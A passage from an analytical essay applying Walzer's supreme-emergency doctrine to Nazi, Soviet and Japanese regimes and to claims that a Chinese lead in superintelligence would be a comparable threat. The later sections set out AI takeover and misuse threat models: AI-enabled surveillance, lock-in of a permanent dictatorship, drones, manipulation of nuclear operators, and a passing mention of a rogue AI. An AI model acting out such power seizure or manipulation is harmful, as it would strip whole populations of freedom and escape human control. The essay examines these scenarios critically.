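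Korea creates another difficulty for Walzer's later standard of communal death. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, and from the late 1930s it pushed the Korean language out of the schools, required worship at Shinto shrines and pressed Koreans to take Japanese names. In 1995 Walzer noted, citing the writer Ian Buruma, that many of those who died at Hiroshima were Korean slave labourers, and that no Japanese memorial mentioned them. Yet the negotiated peace he recommends might have left Korea under Japan's rulers, whose domestic authority was foreign rule to Koreans. A commenter on LFC's post, drawing on Max Hastings's history of the Pacific war, reports that even the peace faction in Tokyo still wanted to keep Korea and Manchuria in July 1945.

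The Asian deaths also weaken one step in Walzer's argument against Stimson. Walzer says the Americans themselves were threatening to carry out the "butchery" that the bomb was supposed to prevent. That is true of the invasion and the firebombing, but in China and Southeast Asia people were dying because of the Japanese occupation. Dolitsky (2025), in *The Enduring Strategic and Moral Debates Over Dropping the Atomic Bombs*, counts Chinese lives among those that the bomb saved. This doesn't justify Hiroshima on Walzer's terms, since only the date of victory was in doubt, but he left out the people who would have died under the occupation if the war had gone on longer.

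Walzer later partly retreated from his verdict on Japan. In his 2006 preface he writes that murderousness, as well as aggression, can make a regime a legitimate candidate for forcible transformation, and he treats the American occupation of Japan as justified regime change. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the Japanese rulers' authority at home was the business of the Japanese people alone. But a right to overthrow a regime is much less than a right to massacre its civilians, so the later passage does not show that Japan passed the nature test.

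Rawls says only that the exemption never held for the United States, which leaves open whether it held for China. In June 1938, six months after Nanjing fell, Chiang Kai-shek's government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese advance, with almost no warning to the people downstream. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese villagers died in the flood and in the hunger and disease that followed. Chiang did not aim at them, so this was not quite the deliberate killing that Walzer discusses. But the danger his government feared is hard to describe as ordinary military expansion.

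The second reading is therefore better, though it has a limit. Japan came close to passing the nature test as a threat to China in 1938, and perhaps passed it, which Walzer's single clause obscures. It never passed the test as a threat to the United States, because it had neither the means nor any known intention to do to Americans what it was doing to the Chinese.

### Why Stalin and not Hitler

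Walzer never grades the Soviet Union in this way. In a parenthesis he calls the view of Stalinism as a great evil "highly plausible", then sets it aside because his defense of nuclear deterrence does not depend on it. He is also wary of the word "evil". In *Arguing About War* (2004), he writes that just war theory uses the word "unjust", and that calling an enemy evil, as one might call the Nazis, is a different judgment with its own philosophical literature. But a government that invokes supreme emergency has to make that judgment.

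In his work on compromise, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tries to explain why Britain was wrong to sign the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938 but right to ally itself with Stalin in 1941. The number of victims cannot explain the difference. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, Margalit holds that Stalin had killed and tortured far more people than Hitler up to that point. He attributes some six million deaths to the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 to the Great Purge of 1937–38. He also compares the Gestapo's prewar force of about 8,000 torturers with the 350,000 people in the Soviet secret police.

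Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, argues that Hitler's evil was different in kind from Stalin's. Morality, in his view, governs how people should treat one another simply because they are all human. Nazi racism rejected that premise by dividing humanity into races and placing some of them outside moral concern altogether. Margalit therefore considers a pact with Hitler a pact with "radical evil", his term for the attempt to eradicate the idea of morality. Stalin's followers still professed a classless society for all of humanity, and Margalit thinks they kept the idea of a shared humanity, though perversely. David Runciman, in The National's *Let's not make a deal*, explains that, on this argument, Stalin could be a hypocrite because he had principles to betray, while Hitler had none.

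According to *Judging Nazism and Communism* in The National Interest, the French thinker Raymond Aron drew a related distinction between the Nazis, who practised extermination as an end in itself, and communists, who practised it as a means to a political or economic end.

### Objections to Margalit's distinction

The obvious objection is that the victims are equally dead. The same article contrasts Aron with Vasily Grossman, Aleksander Wat and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, three eastern European writers who had direct experience of both systems. They judged the two comparably criminal, and even suggested that it is more perverse to commit such crimes in the name of humanity. Runciman adds that Margalit relies heavily on good intentions, which any tyrant can claim, and asks how long anyone is supposed to wait for the better future a tyrant promises.

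Margalit partly answers this. He rejects any politics that sacrifices one generation for the next, an idea he associates with Lenin. He does not excuse Stalin, and he condemns the 1945 Yalta agreement for accepting Stalin's rule over eastern Europe. He claims only that Stalinism was a different evil from Nazism.

Even that claim is doubtful. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that Lenin denied moral standing to entire groups, such as priests and the richer peasants, and spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin". Lenin saw these groups as remnants of a dying stage of history, not as races, but he still thought they had no claim on anyone while they lived. Stalin may not have betrayed his ideal, either. *On the Moral Blindness* (2001) quotes Isaiah Berlin on "the slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals", and if Berlin is right, the ideal itself helped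 to license the killing.

Margalit's own wording is also inconsistent. At the end of his first lecture he calls all systematic cruelty and humiliation radical evil, because it treats humans as nonhumans. That definition includes Stalin's camps and the Japanese experiments on prisoners whom the staff called "logs". Only its doctrine then gives Nazism a special status.

The point about the dead is right as an objection about guilt. A child who starved in Ukraine in 1933 counts for as much as one whom the Germans shot in 1941. But the nature test involves a forecast, and an enemy's motives are evidence of what he will do next. In early 1939, anyone who went by the number of people already killed would have thought Stalin the greater danger to the peoples of Europe, and would have been proved wrong within three years. Many people sensed this at the time. Runciman cites a survey from January 1939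 in which Americans preferred, by 83 percent to 17, that the Soviet Union rather than Germany win a war between the two. He reads the result as prudence, since a victorious Hitler would have been impossible to deal with. That is close to Rawls's point that Hitler accepted no political relationship with his enemies.

### Counting the dead

Historians now give lower estimates of the deaths caused by the Soviet state than many Cold War writers did, mainly because they have gained access to Soviet archives. In a 2011 essay, the American historian Timothy Snyder estimated that Germany deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants and the Soviet Union under Stalin about six million. When he added foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps, the figures rose to more than 12 million for Germany and about nine million for the Soviet Union.

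The comparison depends heavily on whether famine deaths count as deliberate killing. Snyder counts more than three million people who starved in Soviet Ukraine as deliberately killed, because Stalin kept taking grain when he knew people would starve. A historian who saw the famine as callous policy rather than murder would cut the deliberate Soviet total roughly in half. Either way, the Nazi and Soviet totals are both enormous, and the gap between them is too small to explain why one regime would define a moral category and the other would fall outside it.

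Stalin killed mostly Soviet citizens, and mostly in peacetime, while the Germans killed mostly foreigners, over about four years, in lands they had conquered. For a country that fears conquest, this difference matters more than the total number of deaths.

The difference is not clear-cut, however. During the Great Purge the Soviet police shot about 111,000 people, most of them ethnic Poles, in an operation against supposed Polish spies. In the spring of 1940 they shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners taken after the Soviet invasion of eastern Poland. In February 1944 Stalin deported almost all Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia, about half a million men, women and children, and in May he did the same to the Crimean Tatars. By the Soviet government's own records, nearly a quarter of the people it deported from the North Caucasus had died by 1948.

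Primoratz's strict threshold covers expulsion, so Stalin's deportation of the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars meets it, though Britain's situation in 1940 may not. The Soviet Union officially promised equality to all nations, but that promise did nothing to protect these two peoples. This is the best evidence against predicting a regime's actions from its professed ideals.

### From these regimes to a present-day one

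Japan's conduct in China shows that a policy of massacring the people being conquered could be enough to put a present-day authoritarian state in this class, even without death camps or a written plan of extermination. But the Chinese had Nanjing as evidence. Anyone making the same claim about another state would need similar evidence and would also have to name the people in danger, because the same regime can be an ultimate threat to its neighbour and an ordinary enemy to a strong country an ocean away.

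The Soviet case is more ambiguous. After 1945 Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia lost their freedom to governments that Moscow controlled. They suffered police terror and show trials, and in 1956 Soviet tanks crushed a revolt in Hungary. Yet these peoples kept their languages, most institutions of ordinary life and, formally, their states. The prospect of such rule is not a supreme emergency on the strict reading, but it probably is on the loose one. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania fared worse, since Stalin annexed them and deported some 200,000 of their people. A communist party-state that dominates other countries may control them through their own governments, or it may annex them and deport their people, and we cannot tell which from its form of government alone.

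The Soviet Union also changed without being defeated. Within a few years of Stalin's death in 1953, the same party had released most of the prisoners in the camps, and in 1957 it allowed the Chechens to go home. The country was still a dictatorship with the same official ideology, but it no longer killed its citizens by the hundreds of thousands. Nazi Germany went on killing until Allied armies stopped it, though no one can know what it would have become after Hitler. A party's worst years, including those under Mao, are therefore weak evidence about what it would do decades later. They are still some evidence, because the party may keep the institutions that made its atrocities possible.

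Domestic repression falls far short of either of these cases. Asked about Iran, Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, said he would not call even its clerical rule an inhuman regime, his term for one built on cruelty and humiliation. He opposed that rule and thought it might become inhuman. He considered Hitler's evil worse still than an inhuman regime. How a state treats whole peoples under its control is much better evidence than domestic repression, and Stalin's deportations are a reason to examine that treatment even where official doctrine promises equality.

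## The argument that an AI-armed authoritarian state would be a comparable threat

American politicians of both parties now routinely talk about a race with China over artificial intelligence. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, called the phrase "commonplace" and worried that people kept repeating it without a strategy, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Fewer politicians explain how bad it would be to lose. Those who do sometimes choose words that would put a Chinese lead in the same class as a Nazi victory, but none of the people discussed below sets out the whole argument or mentions supreme emergency. Assembled from their separate claims, it runs like this:

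1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state.
2. An authoritarian state could get it first.
3. That state would use it to dominate other countries.
4. Life under its domination would be as bad as life after a Nazi victory.
5. So a lead for such a state passes the nature test.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to making the full argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), his series of essays on the approach of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, covers much of the same ground more cautiously in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) claims less than either essay. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would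 gain from policies that hold them back, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't make its arguments wrong.

### A decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and roughly equal to the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was in 1991. If progress were faster still, he thinks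 a few months might be enough.

Unlike Iraq, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. Amodei is less confident. He suggests that AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches, and he concludes only that relying on deterrence is too big a risk. He also describes how a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

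All of this concerns technology that nobody has built. The Gulf War comparison is a little misleading, since the 100 hours followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition fought with weapons it had spent decades building and learning to use. A laboratory advance does not immediately give a country a stronger army. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei in *The Race to What?*. A country can have the best AI model and still be behind in factories, energy or minerals, and a better model does not by itself produce drones.

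That objection is weaker if China is the country ahead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that it can build more than 200 times as many ships. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) concludes that China may be much better placed to turn powerful AI into military strength. If so, a small Chinese lead in models could matter more than an American lead of the same size.

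Another reason to take the premise seriously is that AI now helps to build better AI, so a lead might grow by itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this feedback. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, as saying that a lead in AI may be "never recoverable". Brose contrasts this with the Cold War, when a country that had fallen behind in missiles could build more. But a lead keeps growing only if the country behind cannot copy the leader, and Chinese companies have been good at copying. A decisive advantage is a real possibility, and more plausible now than when Aschenbrenner wrote, but nobody knows how large a lead it would take or how long the lead would have to last.

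### Who gets there first

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were at most equal to those of America's second-tier companies. He still saw a clear path for China, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China could already make 7-nanometre chips, an older generation that he considered good enough. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the key methods, or even the finished model, and that China could then race ahead with less caution. He acknowledged that Beijing might bungle the effort or stifle AI out of fear for the party's power, but he wouldn't count on it.

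Two years later, he seems to have been right about copying but wrong about chips. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest computing clusters, and China has pulled ahead in both. Chhabra says that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Yet the heads of Chinese AI laboratories say that a lack of computing power is holding them back. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with the United States might be widening.

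Both remarks come from *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony to Congress by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. The testimony, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expresses some of the strongest alarm in these texts. Pottinger says that nearly every other technology depends on AI, so the winner will be either America's alliance or "an axis of totalitarian regimes". But on his own evidence China is well behind and knows it, and the danger he describes depends largely on America selling it the chips to catch up. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute also presents China as dangerous but behind. His *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) calls China a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United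 States by 2030.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months. In May, Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and cited an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in data centers abroad, and training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. A new American rule began to restrict the use of chips abroad on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Washington is divided over selling chips directly to China. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026), the White House has sided with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues that sales keep China dependent on American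 technology, while senators including the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republicans Jim Banks and Tom Cotton want tighter controls. By May the American government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, the H200, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

The Chinese side may also be less committed to the race than Aschenbrenner expected. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and thought Chinese developers might need to speed up. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That could change quickly.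 Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, and in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

The premise requires only that an authoritarian state could get there first, which is true. China is the only plausible candidate. On present evidence it is more likely to come second, and its best chance of coming first is probably to steal or copy an American system.

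### From advantage to domination

Most of the evidence so far concerns machines and factories. Showing that a state would use its advantage to dominate other countries also requires evidence about what its rulers want, and the main texts contain much less of that. Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP and their authoritarian allies." He allows that a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone.

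He cites the party's record instead. It still honours Mao, whose rule he says caused 40 to 80 million deaths. It put a million Uyghurs in concentration camps and crushed a free Hong Kong. It watches its citizens through their phones and through neighbours who inform on them, censors their messages, and takes families to police stations when a child abroad joins a protest. It has made Xi Jinping "dictator-for-life". It talks of conquering and "reeducating" Taiwan, and it wants a world order with China at the centre.

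This is a damning list, but most of it concerns people the party already rules. Only Taiwan and the hoped-for world order involve anyone else, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory. Mao died in 1976, and the Soviet example showed how much a communist party can change after its worst ruler dies. The camps in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, bear most directly on the nature test because they involve the treatment of a whole people. Showing what Beijing wants from other countries would take much better evidence than a list like this.

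Aschenbrenner has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the party's character. Superintelligence would let its owners crush opposition and impose their "grand plan for humanity", and he thinks anyone would find it hard to resist doing so. This is believable, but it applies to Washington too. He thinks the difference lies in institutions, and says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. The Gulf War supports this point more than he notices. The coalition stopped after destroying Iraq's army, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. The coalition's decisive advantage did not lead to domination, though a defender of the argument can reply that democracies led it.

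Amodei is more explicit that the danger is not confined to dictatorships. He ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression:

- **The Chinese Communist Party** comes first because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei says he feels no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims.
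- **Democracies with advanced AI** come second. So few people are needed to operate these tools that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens.
- **Other non-democratic countries with large data centers** could seize the machines, though most of them cannot build leading models.
- **AI companies** come last. He finds this awkward to say as the head of one, but he thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its users.

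A list like this shows who would have the means and the opportunity. It doesn't fit well with a comparison to the Nazis, since nobody listing the threats to Europe in 1940 would have put Britain directly below Germany. Amodei's later wording is similarly limited to capability. In a passage Bauschard quotes from the September essay, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and says Chinese projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

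Others are more definite about China's intentions. Chhabra says the party seeks "run-the-table dominance", but he means dominance of critical technologies and supply chains, which is far less than ruling other peoples. At a hearing in June 2025, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said that Chinese AI of human level or above "will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Aschenbrenner and Amodei claim far less certainty than that.

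The best defense of this premise is that certainty would come too late, as it would have for Britain in 1940. But Britain could judge Germany by its record in Poland, and the evidence that Beijing would treat foreign countries that way is the weakest part of the argument.

### As bad as a Nazi victory

Earlier dictators needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refused. Amodei and Anthropic think AI could remove this limit. It could read a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI companion could use years of knowledge about someone to gradually shape their opinions. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen and would fire on a crowd if ordered, which soldiers might refuse to do. Amodei thinks "a global totalitarian dictatorship" would be possible if one government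 had all this and no other country could match it.

This picture includes the degradation of the living and the enormous reach that Walzer saw in Nazism, but it mostly leaves out the murder of whole peoples. Aschenbrenner raises that possibility twice. He imagines a biological weapon that could kill "anybody but Han Chinese" and elsewhere, without naming a country, drones that could kill every member of an opposing nation. Either would pass the strictest version of the nature test, but he mentions them as things that advanced technology might make possible and gives no evidence that Beijing wants them. Without that evidence, the world he describes is one of permanent surveillance and obedience. It would probably qualify on the loose reading of Walzer, under which the loss of a community's freedom is enough. On the strict reading, which requires massacre, enslavement or expulsion, supporters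 of the argument would have to show that such total control amounts to enslavement.

Another version of the argument rests on lock-in, the possibility that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictatorships have ended through defeat, revolt, a coup or the death of the dictator. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could eliminate nearly all of these threats, because a perfectly obedient robot army would never join a coup or a popular rebellion. Amodei writes of a totalitarian state from which people "can't escape". A milder tyranny that lasted for centuries might then be worse in total than a crueler one that lasted for twelve years. Igor Primoratz dropped enslavement from his list partly because slaves can hope for freedom later, and permanence would undermine that reason. This version of the argument does not require the party to be as murderous as the Nazis, but it does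 require a confident prediction that no future ruler would relent, no rival AI would appear and no machine would fail, over a period much longer than anyone has managed to forecast. The risk is also not limited to the party, because anyone who built such a system could lock it in, including a democracy that later became a dictatorship.

### Who actually makes the Nazi comparison

Some people do compare Beijing with Nazi Germany, but these three examples are not about AI. The Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz, accusing China of spreading antisemitism, told a hearing that it was following the "Nazi playbook" by using TikTok to "brainwash" American youth. Lo mocks the charge as free of facts in *US politician claims China is spreading antisemitism. Really*, a column in the South China Morning Post. In 2019 the Australian politician Andrew Hastie likened the West's faith that trade would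 make China democratic to the Maginot Line, the French forts that failed to stop the German army in 1940. His comparison was mainly about Western complacency. In 2020 Marie van der Zyl, then president of the Board of Deputies of British Jews, wrote to the Chinese ambassador in London about similarities between the reported treatment of the Uyghurs and what happened in Nazi Germany. Only her comparison concerns anything like the nature test.

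Aschenbrenner implies the comparison. "Twice in the 20th century tyranny threatened the globe," he writes, and he warns against believing that the threat is gone for good. He does not name the two tyrannies, though one is surely Nazi Germany and the other is probably the Soviet Union. He also opens the chapter with a quotation from Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", which is about the destructive power of future weapons. The quotation may remind readers of 1940, though Churchill wrote it when Hitler was still a minor politician.

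Amodei comes closer to comparing such a state to Nazi Germany in the title of his section on seizing power, "The odious apparatus". In his speech of June 4, 1940, just after the evacuation from Dunkirk, Churchill spoke of countries falling into the grip of the Gestapo and "all the odious apparatus of Nazi rule". Walzer thinks Britain's supreme emergency began that summer. Amodei does not explain the allusion. Where he mentions Nazi Germany by name, he compares it to a rogue AI system, and he pairs it with the Soviet Union as an example of a country that people feared would take over the world.

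Most of the others compare the rivalry with China to the Cold War. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in 2025 that "we are in a new Cold War", as MeriTalk reports. Opening a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he called AI the space race of the 21st century. Pottinger uses the word "axis", but his model for winning is Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, which worried the Soviets. Marc Thiessen, a conservative columnist, thinks falling behind in AI would be far worse than falling behind the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, writes in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* that the contest might decide "the fate of the free world" and that China could bring its police methods "even into American homes". These are very serious claims, but the Cold War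 is the wrong precedent for invoking supreme emergency, since Walzer never counted the Soviet Union as that kind of threat.

Anthropic makes the weakest claim. It objects to the word "race" because the word implies a finish line, after which one side has won for good. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers have broken into more critical systems, cheap Chinese data centers have spread through poorer countries, and the military balance has shifted toward Beijing. That would be bad for the United States, but it would not be sensible to compare it to Nazi Germany.

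### Russia and North Korea

The argument covers authoritarian states in general but applies differently to each. North Korea has almost no AI industry, so Amodei considers it a lesser risk than China despite its extreme repression. Aschenbrenner worries that it could steal a model. He cites American assessments that North Korea has a national program to develop biological weapons but only a "limited ability" to engineer them genetically, and asks what would happen if AI removed that limit. He fears blackmail or mass death. North Korea could threaten to destroy another people without being able to rule it, and Walzer treats such threats separately, in his defense of nuclear deterrence.

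Russia has a worse recent record abroad than China. It invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, which bears directly on Walzer's later standard of communal death. But Russia does not make leading AI models and is unlikely to get superintelligence first. Of the authoritarian states, China has shown the most AI capability, but it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Calling these states an "axis" obscures this difference by treating Russia's conduct as proof of China's intentions.

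### What the argument would license

The argument's least drastic use is to justify keeping advanced chips out of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's export controls came partly from the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But export controls don't harm civilians in the way the war convention forbids, so a government can defend them on much weaker grounds than a threat comparable to Nazi Germany.

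Others use the argument to oppose slowing AI development. Thiessen says the real threat to humanity is that Americans will panic, "hit the brakes" and lose to China. In June 2026 Bessent called China overtaking the United States the technology's "biggest risk" (Office of Senator Jim Banks 2026). Aschenbrenner and Amodei start from a similar fear but reach a different conclusion. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that America can use, say, six months of it for safety. He expects that with a lead of only two months both sides would race "no holds barred". In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for slower progress, though in the passage Bauschard discusses he would slow down only as much as the American lead allows.

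Aschenbrenner also proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. This is a reasonable plan for a hostile great power, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it for Hitler, with whom, as Rawls said, no political relationship was possible. The two governments have already started talking. jacquesthibs reports that the day after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI.

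The most extreme responses are sabotage and war. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts that states will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the enemy gains a permanent lead, though he does not recommend it. Amodei would have democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but he warns against the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. He thinks much stronger measures against the risks of AI would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed in January 2026. An American lead could give Beijing the same incentive to resort to sabotage or war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed it was losing its chance.

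A strike on a data center that runs an enemy's weapons would be an attack on a military target, subject to the usual rules about unintended deaths. None of these authors proposes killing civilians on purpose, which is the only thing the doctrine of supreme emergency was meant to excuse. Rushing to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it is a harder case, because a government that did so would risk the lives of everyone on earth, including billions of people in countries that are not in the race. The doctrine does not strictly cover this, since the government would not intend their deaths. But the reasoning is close to Walzer's wager of 1940, and it works only if the evil to be prevented is as great as it was then.

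## What the Chinese Communist Party wants from other countries

A Chinese lead in AI could be a supreme emergency only if Beijing would use it to do something terrible to other peoples. Aschenbrenner says he does not know whether it would. Specialists have argued about the party's foreign aims for decades, but they have nearly always assumed that other states can still resist China. To guess what China's leaders would do if nobody could resist them, we have to rely on what they say, how they have treated other countries and how they rule their own.

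### The case for limited aims

In *What Does China Want?*, an article in *International Security*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) make the best-known recent case that Beijing does not want to dominate the world. They analyzed about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, using text-analysis software to help track how the party uses the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". Their main sources were People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee; Qiushi, the party's policy magazine; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials.

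Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power that worries mostly about its own stability. Abroad, it cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its trade. Almost every major issue for Beijing today goes back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century. China's concerns did not expand as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Kang and colleagues find little talk of global leadership and no effort to export the party's ideology. They see no evidence that China threatens the existence of any neighbor whose territory it does not already claim.

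Governments lie about their intentions, but the article argues that Beijing teaches the same peaceful message to children in primary school, so it must at least want its own people to believe it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, adds that drilling a message into 1.4 billion people makes it harder for a government to contradict it later. The post also accuses hawks of treating every hostile Chinese statement as sincere and every friendly one as a trick, and prefers to take both at face value. On this view, China is mostly peaceful but will use coercion over a short list of "core interests", and may use force over Taiwan.

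One of the newsletter's readers replied that rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate anyone. They talk about protecting trade, reuniting a people or recovering lost land, so Chinese official language would probably look much the same whether or not Beijing had larger ambitions. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, similarly argues that the data show only what China says it wants. A government may also want its people to believe things it doesn't believe itself.

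The word counts also have problems. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), a set of letters replying to the article, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name will miss. People's Daily also roughly halved its foreign coverage after 2013. A study described in the University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage* attributes the decline under Xi more to domestic politics than to China's interests abroad. If so, counting words in the newspaper will make China look more inward-looking than it is.

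### The case that Beijing wants to displace America

*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from different texts. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden administration, collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior party officials, some of which describe private meetings. He argues that China has followed three strategies since 1989: first blunting American power over China, then, from 2008, building its own dominance in Asia, and, since about 2016, pursuing both goals worldwide.

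In Doshi's account, Beijing changed its strategy each time its view of American strength changed. The Tiananmen protests, the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War made the United States look very threatening. The 2008 financial crisis made it look weaker, as did Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016.

Doshi also thinks China wants an order in which American troops have left Japan and Korea and America's alliances in Asia have ended. China's neighbors would defer to it, and it would rule Taiwan and settle the disputes in the East and South China Seas. Further away, it would have military bases, "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, and enough influence in international institutions to favor autocratic norms over liberal ones.

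That would be a worse world for most people who value political freedom. But Beijing's ambition is to be obeyed, and Doshi explicitly studies how a rising power displaces a dominant one "short of war". He doesn't suggest that Beijing means to exterminate, enslave or expel the people of the countries it would dominate. Denny Roy, another critic of Kang and colleagues, writes in Asia Times that the danger for most of the region is "Finlandization", in which Beijing gains a veto over its neighbors' policies. The word comes from the Cold War, when Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign affairs but kept its elections, parliament and market economy.

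The disagreement between Kang and Doshi therefore matters a great deal for American defense policy but much less for the nature test. On the strict reading, China's aims fail the test even if Doshi is right about all of them. On the loose reading, they could meet it if Beijing actually ended a country's political life, but not if it only won ordinary deference, like Finland's toward the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

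But neither side is describing a China with superintelligence, and China's aims might grow with its power. Kang and colleagues reply that China claims the same territory now as it did when it was very poor. Roy answers that those claims were already vast and have grown slightly in Bhutan, and that the main change is that Beijing enforces them more aggressively. One of the letters in the *Correspondence* agrees that China has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals are the same.

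Both sides could be right about this. If so, a decisive advantage would first allow Beijing to enforce all its existing claims. Whether it would stop there is uncertain, partly because nobody outside the party knows exactly what the claims are. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin find that the boundaries of China's "core interests" are blurred, perhaps on purpose. And if Doshi is right that Beijing expands its goals whenever America looks weaker, a huge Chinese lead in AI would probably lead it to expand them again.

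Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, asks in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* what evidence would persuade the hawks that they are wrong. Liu reasonably objects that if China's weapons and its fear of being contained both prove ambition, nothing could count against the hawks' theory. Liu also distinguishes between wanting to dominate East Asia, wanting to dominate the world, wanting more influence over Australia and preparing to invade it. Warships and missiles may be evidence for any of these. For a comparison with the Nazis, the most useful evidence is what China has done to people it has defeated or could easily defeat.

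### What China has done abroad

Between March 1938 and March 1939, Germany annexed Austria, took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, occupied the rest of the Czech lands and forced Lithuania to hand over the port of Memel. It then invaded ten countries in 22 months, starting with Poland in September 1939 and ending with the Soviet Union in June 1941.

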